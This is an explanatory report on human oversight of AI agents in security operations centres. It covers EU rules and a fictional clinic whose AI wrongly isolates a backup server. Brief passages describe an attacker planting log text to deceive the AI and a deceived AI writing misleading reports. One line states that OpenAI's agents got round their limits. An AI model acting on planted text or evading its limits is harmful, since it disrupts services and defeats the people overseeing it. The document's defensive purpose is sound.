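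The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates for the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those covered by Annex I. These dates apply even if the technical standards aren't ready.

A provider that follows the harmonised standards for high-risk AI is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared.

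High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules apply to public authorities. Vendors update AI security products often, so a product bought in 2026 may not stay exempt.

The Omnibus also weakened the AI literacy duty, which has applied since February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Abreu Advogados explains that organisations must still promote adequate knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure a specific level. This duty is the closest the Act comes to requiring training for most non-expert SOC operators.

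### When an AI's mistake must be reported

NIS2 mainly covers organisations with at least 50 staff, or above certain financial limits, in listed sectors such as healthcare, energy and managed security services. It would not normally cover a clinic with 20 staff, but it might cover the clinic's security provider. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies to both.

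| | NIS2 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk |
| First deadline | Early warning within 24 hours | Notification within 72 hours |
| What follows | Fuller notification within 72 hours, then a final report within a month of that notification | Further details as they become available |

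The 24-hour and 72-hour periods start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident or breach. If a hospital realises at 8 a.m. on Monday that it has a significant incident, its NIS2 early warning is due by 8 a.m. on Tuesday and its fuller notification by 8 a.m. on Thursday.

When an AI isolates a device or disables an account by mistake, the result can be a reportable incident under NIS2. The directive defines an incident by its effect, which includes compromising the availability of data or services, whether or not an attack caused it. Disabling every account at a large hospital for a day would almost certainly be serious enough to report, though isolating one bookkeeper's laptop rarely would be.

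The same event can be a personal data breach even if nobody stole any data. The GDPR's definition includes the loss of personal data, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, counts temporary loss of access as a breach, except during planned maintenance. One of its examples is a hospital that can't reach critical patient data, which could put patients at risk.

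A vendor can reasonably argue that containment is a security measure, not a breach of security, when the AI stops a real attack and the organisation accepted the resulting outage in advance. The attack itself may still be reportable. The argument is much weaker when the AI was wrong, because nobody planned the outage and patients or customers lose the service just as they would in an attack.

The operator doesn't need to know the cause before sending the first report. NIS2's early warning covers only basic points, such as whether the organisation suspects a malicious act. An operator who spends all day working out whether the AI or an attacker caused the outage could miss the deadline. The GDPR also requires organisations to document every personal data breach, including those they don't have to report.

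These rules may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the Commission's proposed amendments to NIS2 and the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026.

### Guidance outside the EU

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance that organisations in other countries also use. Its incident response guide, SP 800-61 Revision 3 (2025), follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes to aim for. Under the framework, organisations should record what responders do during an investigation and protect those records from alteration. It would make sense to keep the same protected records of an AI's actions.

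The framework doesn't require approval before containment. Its examples include containment carried out automatically by security software, manually by responders, or by an outside provider. During recovery, organisations should check that backups and restored systems are sound before returning to normal work.

NIST published a preliminary draft of its cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to three problems: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The first two apply to a SOC's AI, because attackers can target it and the SOC uses it for defence.

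Also in December 2025, the US and Australian cyber agencies, joined by the UK's and several others, published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They call for human oversight and for failsafes that let AI fail without disrupting critical operations. The principles are meant for places like factories and power stations, but an office also needs a fallback, such as its ordinary detection rules.

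### What a small organisation without an expert can do

Oversight under the AI Act depends on the deployer being able to find a competent person. Where the Act doesn't apply, the organisation still needs someone who can tell whether the AI has made a serious mistake. A small organisation can train its operator, buy the expertise or limit what the AI may do.

**Training the operator** works best for specific tasks that the organisation can test and time in a drill, such as stopping the AI, releasing a laptop, saving the logs and sending an early warning. A short course won't teach someone to investigate attacks, and even the professionals in Bono's phishing trial often accepted the AI's mistakes.

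Training also can't provide continuous cover. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time staff before allowing for holidays and sickness. An organisation with only one IT generalist can't do that.

**Hiring outside expertise** solves more of the problem. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people but doesn't require them to be employees. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so an outside analyst could be the overseer. If a managed provider runs the AI under its own authority, the provider may be the deployer.

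A contract for monitoring doesn't guarantee that a person does the monitoring. Providers such as Sophos let AI close many cases, so a customer could pay for expertise and mostly get another AI's decisions. The contract should state when a qualified person reviews the AI's work, how quickly that person answers the phone and whether they can stop the AI without asking the customer. It should also require the provider to report serious mistakes early enough for the customer to meet its own deadlines.

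The provider won't know everything about the business. An outside analyst may understand the attack but not know that isolating an old server will disable the door locks. Someone at the organisation has to supply that information and be available when the analyst needs a decision.

**Limiting what the AI can do** is the only safeguard that works when nobody notices its mistake. An agent with read-only access can't isolate the wrong server overnight, but it can't stop a real attack either. Limits on containment don't prevent missed attacks, so the organisation also has to restrict which alerts the AI may close.

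Most small organisations should first decide what the AI may do by itself, because that determines how much expertise they need. The AI can isolate ordinary laptops by itself if the operator has practised releasing them. It should leave important servers and emergency accounts to a qualified person who can respond at any hour and who should also review a sample of the alerts the AI closes. If the organisation can't afford that person, it shouldn't give the AI powers that only an expert could supervise.

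## A worked example of one wrongful containment in a small clinic

The clinic in this example and its staff, times and prices are fictional, but the AI's mistake is based on a real one. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night look like data theft, and the model had no information showing that the organisation had scheduled them.

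That model only raised alerts, whereas the clinic's AI can also isolate machines and disable accounts. One analyst in the same interviews thought that locking an account by accident was no big deal, because an administrator could unlock it the next day. That may be true of one person's account, but software also signs in with accounts, and a whole clinic can depend on a single software account.

### What happens at 02:10

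The clinic has 20 staff, including three doctors, and no IT department. A contractor looks after the computers during office hours, and the office manager supervises the security AI. Every night at 02:00, a backup server copies the patient records, encrypts the copy and sends it to a storage company. To read the records, the server signs in with the same account the patient record system uses, because this was the easiest setup.

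This week the storage company moved the clinic's backups to a new internet address. At 02:10 the AI detects a large encrypted transfer to an unfamiliar address and classifies it as theft. It isolates the backup server and disables the account.

Acting first is defensible at that hour. A real thief could copy every record before anyone woke up, while a mistaken containment does little harm until staff arrive. The clinic has more than five hours to correct the mistake, but the AI emails the office manager, who is asleep.

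### The first hour

At 07:30 a receptionist tries to open a patient's record and gets an error about a failed sign-in. If the clinic has prepared well, the next hour might go like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 07:34 | The office manager opens the AI's status page on her phone. She writes down the time, in case a reporting deadline starts now. |
| 07:36 | She switches the AI to detect-only mode and leaves the server and account as they are. |
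| 07:38 | She tells the senior doctor, who starts the paper plan for patients. |
| 07:40 | She calls the clinic's outside security expert and reads out the status page. |
| 07:55 | The expert calls back, signs in and saves the logs. |
| 08:00 | The clinic opens on paper. |
| 08:10 | She phones the storage company, using the number on its contract, and asks whether the new address is theirs. The expert checks the backup schedule. |
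| 08:30 | Both checks support the backup explanation. The expert starts restoring the records. |

She might be tempted to turn the backup server off, or to ask a chatbot whether she should. Sleeba C and Nath (2026), in *Bridging the First-Hour Gap*, studied this problem for police officers who reach the scene of a cyberattack before any specialist does. They asked the chatbot DeepSeek in five different ways whether to shut down a computer that might have ransomware. Three answers were to shut it down and two were not to. This shows that the answer can depend on the wording, though five chosen examples don't give an error rate.

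Official advice also conflicts, with some agencies recommending immediate shutdown to stop ransomware spreading and others recommending disconnecting the computer first. Sleeba C and Nath advise against immediate shutdown because it can destroy evidence and encryption keys held in memory. The AI has already disconnected the clinic's server, so shutting the server down would gain little.

The doctors decide how to treat patients, following a plan they wrote in advance. Each evening, the clinic prints a list of the next day's patients, with their allergies, current medicines and reason for the visit. The doctors see the patients they can treat safely with that information and postpone the rest. Emergencies go to hospital as usual. A doctor who is unsure about a prescription phones the patient's pharmacy or waits for the record. Staff type up the paper notes later and shred the list.

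### What the screen has to show

The status page should answer the office manager's questions without security terms:

| Question | Answer on the page |
|---|---|
| What did the AI do? | At 02:10 it cut the backup server off from the network and disabled the account "records-service". |
| Why? | The server was sending a large amount of encrypted data to an address it had not used before. This can mean theft. |
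| What has stopped working? | Patient records on every computer. Last night's backup did not finish. Phones and email are not affected. |
| What has nobody checked? | Whether a backup was due, and who owns the address. |
| What can you undo? | Each action separately. If this is an attack, undoing either one could let the attacker back in, so call the expert first. |
| Whom do you call? | The expert's number, then a second number if nobody answers within 15 minutes. |

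Ordinary software can fill in most of this from the AI's log, but the log won't include what has stopped working. For that, somebody must already have recorded that the patient records depend on the account the AI disabled. *Consistent and Compatible Modelling of Cyber Intrusions and Incident Response* (2025) describes a formal version of this record, which links each step of a response plan to a model of the operations it affects. A small clinic could use a spreadsheet with a line for each server and shared account. The contractor can fill it in with help from the software suppliers, and test doubtful entries one evening by disabling an account and seeing what stops.

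The page also has to work when the clinic's own systems are down. If the office manager needs the clinic's network or a disabled account to open it, she may never see it.

### Three explanations for the same screen

At 07:34 the office manager can't tell which of three things has happened, because the page would look the same in each case. The AI may have mistaken the backup for an attack. Someone may really be using the backup server to steal records. Or an attacker may have deceived the AI, for example by planting log text that describes the storage company's address as a criminal server.

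| Step | The AI is wrong | The attack is real | An attacker deceived the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both actions in place | Safe for the data, but records stay closed | Safe for the data, and necessary | Safe for the data, but prolongs the disruption the attacker wanted |
| Undo both actions | Safe | Lets the attacker back in | Reopens records, but the AI may repeat the containment |
| Switch the AI to detect-only mode | Safe | Existing containment holds, but the AI can't contain anything new | Safe and necessary |
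| Save the logs and call the expert | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The office manager can therefore save the logs, call the expert and start the paper plan before she knows the cause. If the attack is real, the attacker could move to another computer while the AI is in detect-only mode and can't respond. That risk is small if the expert calls back within 15 minutes, and much larger if nobody does.

The expert can also give the records account a new password, allow it to sign in only from the records server, and leave the backup server isolated. If the AI was wrong, the clinic gets its records back and only the backup is late. If the attack is real, the stolen password no longer works. The expert must first check that the attacker hasn't reached the records server too, because a new password wouldn't help if they had. If an attacker deceived the AI, the expert also needs to review the alerts the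 AI recently closed, because the false alarm may have been a distraction.

### Why stop and undo must be separate

The office manager needs very little information to decide to stop the AI from taking further action. But to safely undo what it has already done, someone has to know whether the attack is real.

If one button both stopped the AI and undid its actions, she would have to decide whether to press it without knowing if the attack was real. Pressing it during a real attack would release the server and give the attacker the account back, but if the AI had been deceived, not pressing it would let the AI keep disabling accounts, perhaps including hers. With separate buttons, she can stop the AI at 07:36 and wait for the expert to check before undoing anything.

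Undoing the isolation without stopping the AI also fails, because the backup restarts once someone reconnects the server, and the AI detects the same suspicious transfer and isolates the server again. Each action also needs its own undo control so that the expert can reopen the records while keeping the backup server isolated.

The stop control should leave the AI in detect-only mode because the clinic still needs to know what is happening. If the attack is real, the attacker may try another computer. If the expert restores the account, new alerts will help show whether that was a mistake. An office manager is also more likely to press a button that leaves monitoring on than one that turns off the clinic's security.

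Detect-only mode has to prevent the AI from closing alerts as well as from containing machines. A deceived AI may keep writing misleading reports, so the ordinary detection rules should run alongside it. Someone also has to read the alerts overnight, because nothing will contain an attack automatically. If the AI has exceeded its authority, the clinic needs the full stopping sequence from the 2026 incidents.

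A product might not have these controls. Microsoft's customers, for example, must open a support case to get a detect-only setting for automatic attack disruption.

### The same morning, with and without the controls

Suppose the AI was wrong. The clinic opens at 08:00 and has 12 appointments an hour. Each postponed appointment costs it £60 in lost income and staff time.

Without the controls, the AI's email gives an incident number and the words "data exfiltration contained". The office manager doesn't connect this with the patient records. She restarts the receptionist's computer, then the router. The IT contractor starts work at 09:00, and by 10:30 he has found the disabled account and the isolated server. He restores both and the backup resumes, but within minutes the AI disables the account and isolates the server again.

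The contractor now finds the AI's email and realises that he may have let a thief back in. Nobody at the clinic can tell him whether he did. They spend until 13:30 finding a security company that will take a new customer that day. The company confirms at 15:15 that the transfer was a backup, and the records are available again at 15:30. The clinic has no plan for working on paper, so it has postponed every appointment since 08:00.

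With the controls in place, the morning follows the timetable above and the records reopen at 09:00. The doctors use paper for six of the first hour's 12 patients. The expert keeps the backup server isolated until later that morning.

| | Without the controls | With the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours without records | 7.5 | 1 |
| Postponed appointments | 90 (£5,400) | 6 (£360) |
| Outside help | £1,900 | £300 |
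| Typing up paper notes | None | £20 |
| Total | £7,300 | £680 |

The office manager could have avoided even the £680 by undoing both actions at 07:36, but she didn't know then that the AI was wrong. If letting a thief back in would cost £100,000, waiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real attack is more than about one in 150.

The controls still left a gap, because the expert was available all night but nobody called until 07:40. In *How Ready is Your Ready?*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2022) had experts review incident response plans, and one stressed that a person must be involved in decisions about critical accounts. At night, that person could review the action immediately afterwards, provided the software phones them. Two hours of the expert's time at a night rate of £300 an hour would have cost £600, only £80 less than the morning cost, but no doctor would have had to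 treat a patient without the full record.

### The minimum controls

This table gives the estimated yearly costs to the fictional clinic of the four events an AI can cause: a wrongful containment, a missed attack, a deception by an attacker and an action outside its authority.

| Control | Event | Cost | What a non-expert must do | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the AI can change alone | Wrongful containment, deception, action outside authority | No fee, but a slower response to some attacks | Agree the list with the expert | Strong while the limits hold, though OpenAI's agents got round theirs |
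| Plain status page and list of dependencies | Wrongful containment | £500 | Read it and check what has stopped | Weak: one reported case of professionals mistaking containment for an attack |
| Stop control that leaves detect-only mode on | Deception, action outside authority, repeated wrongful containment | No fee, but no automatic containment while it is on | Press it and call the expert | Moderate: real incidents show the need, but no trial has tested it |
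| Separate undo for each action | Wrongful containment | No fee | Practise on a laptop, and wait for the expert on anything shared | Moderate: vendors document how it works and where it fails |
| Audit log the AI can't alter | All four | £200 | Compare ten entries a month with another log | Moderate: investigators relied on such records in 2026 |
| Sample of closed alerts with verdicts hidden | Missed attack | £1,200 | Draw the sample and hide the verdicts | Strong for the problem, from a randomised trial, but the remedy is untested |
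| Phone numbers for checking the AI's claims | Deception, wrongful containment | An hour of staff time | Call the number on the list | Weak: laboratory tests of the attack, and only reasoning for the remedy |
| Agreement with an outside expert | All four | £2,400, plus hourly fees | Call and describe what has happened | Weak: no direct test |
| Printed instructions, paper plan and drills | Wrongful containment, real attack | £700 | Practise | Weak but direct: a field study of five people |

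The fees and estimates come to £5,000 a year. The controls saved £6,620 in this example, so on money alone they would pay for themselves only if the clinic had a morning like this about every 16 months, which is probably too often to expect. The better argument for them is that most would also help in a real attack, and that the calculation leaves out harm to patients. A clinic that can't afford them can reduce the cost by giving the AI less power.

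### What to agree with the outside expert

The agreement should say how soon a qualified person will speak to the clinic. An automatic reply or a ticket number doesn't count. In the example, the expert responded in 15 minutes. A cheaper agreement with a four-hour response would have added about £1,350 to the cost of that morning, because each extra hour of working on paper costs £360.

It also has to settle who can make which decisions. A security chief whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor is responsible when a language model makes a mistake. The clinic can't wait for an answer at 07:40, so its agreement could let the office manager stop the AI without asking anyone, and let the expert release or extend a containment without waiting for a director. The senior doctor would decide which patients to see. The agreement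 should also name who has the final word if a doctor urgently needs the records while the expert still suspects an attack.

The expert needs a working account on the clinic's systems and a copy of the dependency list before anything goes wrong. The clinic should also ask what happens when many customers call at once, as they probably would after a failure like CrowdStrike's. If the expert works for the AI's vendor, the clinic may want someone else to review serious mistakes, because the vendor has an interest in finding that its product was right.

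### Instructions that a layperson can follow

The best evidence on written instructions comes from Stevens and colleagues, who studied incident response playbooks written for people to follow. Twelve technical staff at two organisations wrote two playbooks each. Experts judged 11 of the 24 not detailed enough for real use. The weakest all omitted essential communication details, such as whom to contact.

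The researchers then tested two of the highest-rated playbooks with staff at one of the organisations by simulating attacks without warning. Two experienced people investigated the first attack within an hour of detecting it, although they mostly credited their own knowledge rather than the playbook. A junior technician didn't recognise the alert for 14 days, though it appeared on their screen at least 19 times. The same technician also missed the second attack, and the researchers ended that exercise after 11 days.

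Staff then rewrote the playbooks with click-by-click instructions, exact commands, clear titles and a table of contents. They talked through both attacks and made sheets showing whom to tell what. Junior staff could also ask senior colleagues for help. In the third exercise, the same technician and a colleague who had joined two weeks earlier detected the attack in three and five minutes and finished in 90 and 104 minutes.

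This is encouraging, but the researchers changed several things at once, and the first technician had already done two exercises. Both technicians were security staff, so an office manager would probably need even simpler instructions. *SoK* (2026), a review of what influences incident response, reports that playbooks can help make up for inexperience but depend on preparation and mentoring.

The clinic should test its instructions on someone who didn't write them, such as a receptionist. The tester gets the printed page and a fake alert, while the author watches without helping and then rewrites any step where the tester hesitated. The page should begin with what the reader will notice, such as "Patient records won't open", because an office manager won't look under "credential misuse".

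It should also include a form for the call to the expert, with spaces for the time, what has stopped, what the AI did and what anyone has touched since. In Stevens and colleagues' first exercise, a supervisor rejected three of the junior technician's reports because they lacked detail. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), a study of training for SOC analysts, found a similar weakness. In one session, only one of five trainees fully understood the scenario and two completed every task. The researchers concluded that trainees need either training in reporting or a template.

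### Why AI shouldn't write the plan that morning

An AI could write a plan for the exact incident in seconds. According to *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026), such plans typically run to two or three pages, while playbooks often exceed 40. But the operator would then have to check the plan, which an office manager can't do.

*IRCopilot* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 12 simulated incidents, with a person carrying out their instructions without checking them or adding any judgement. The two best models each resolved five of the 12. One of them got 87% of the steps right, but a single failed step was enough to fail an incident. Of the 174 failures across all five models, 74 came from a wrong strategy and 30 from wrong commands. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably do better, but the person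 in the test was an expert who could at least enter the commands correctly.

*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) presents a method meant to filter out plausible but wrong actions. A model proposes several actions, predicts the result of each and picks the one with the fastest predicted recovery. On logs from past incidents, this shortened recovery by up to 22% compared with leading general models. However, the same model makes both the proposals and the predictions, so if it misclassifies a backup as data theft, it may also predict that isolating the server will help.

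AI is more useful here before an incident, when it can draft the clinic's instructions for the expert to correct and a receptionist to test without patients waiting.

### Drills and fading skills

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge observed that the first people to supervise automated systems used to do the work by hand. The systems are therefore "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies this passage to security staff. More reliable automation makes the problem worse, because people get less practice at the work they must take over when the automation fails.

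Later evidence partly supports her. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of 19 experienced doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom they found a certain type of growth fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterward. But the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect this rate, and other measures of the doctors' performance didn't fall significantly. The study therefore gives reason for concern but doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill.

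According to the same paper, the evidence from aviation is better established. Pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at following what is happening, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. If this also applies to security, the office manager will remember how to press the stop button but get worse at judging when to press it. The junior technician in Stevens and colleagues' study similarly failed to recognise the alert on the screen.

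The office manager may never have had the skill to do the AI's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who rely on AI agents may never build the knowledge they need to take over from them. The outside expert is more at risk of losing existing skill, because their firm may let AI handle most alerts. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that keeping people involved in work that AI does better reduces output now but builds their skill. The clinic can ask how often the firm's analysts investigate alerts without AI.

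A useful drill therefore begins with an unexplained problem. The contractor sets up a practice copy of the record system with no real patient records, then disables its account one morning without telling the office manager. A receptionist reports that records won't open. The office manager has to find the cause, stop the AI, call the expert and use the paper plan, while someone times her. If she starts to cancel real appointments, the contractor should tell her at once that it is an exercise.

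Two drills a year may not be enough. The junior technician partly blamed the second failure on being less familiar with the playbook after several weeks' holiday. A year after the study, the organisation was going through its playbooks every month but hadn't run another surprise exercise, because its staff were too busy. A clinic will have the same difficulty, so it should schedule the drills and pay for the hours in advance. Between drills, the office manager can spend ten minutes a month finding the stop control, calling the expert's number and checking that the printed instructions still match the screen.
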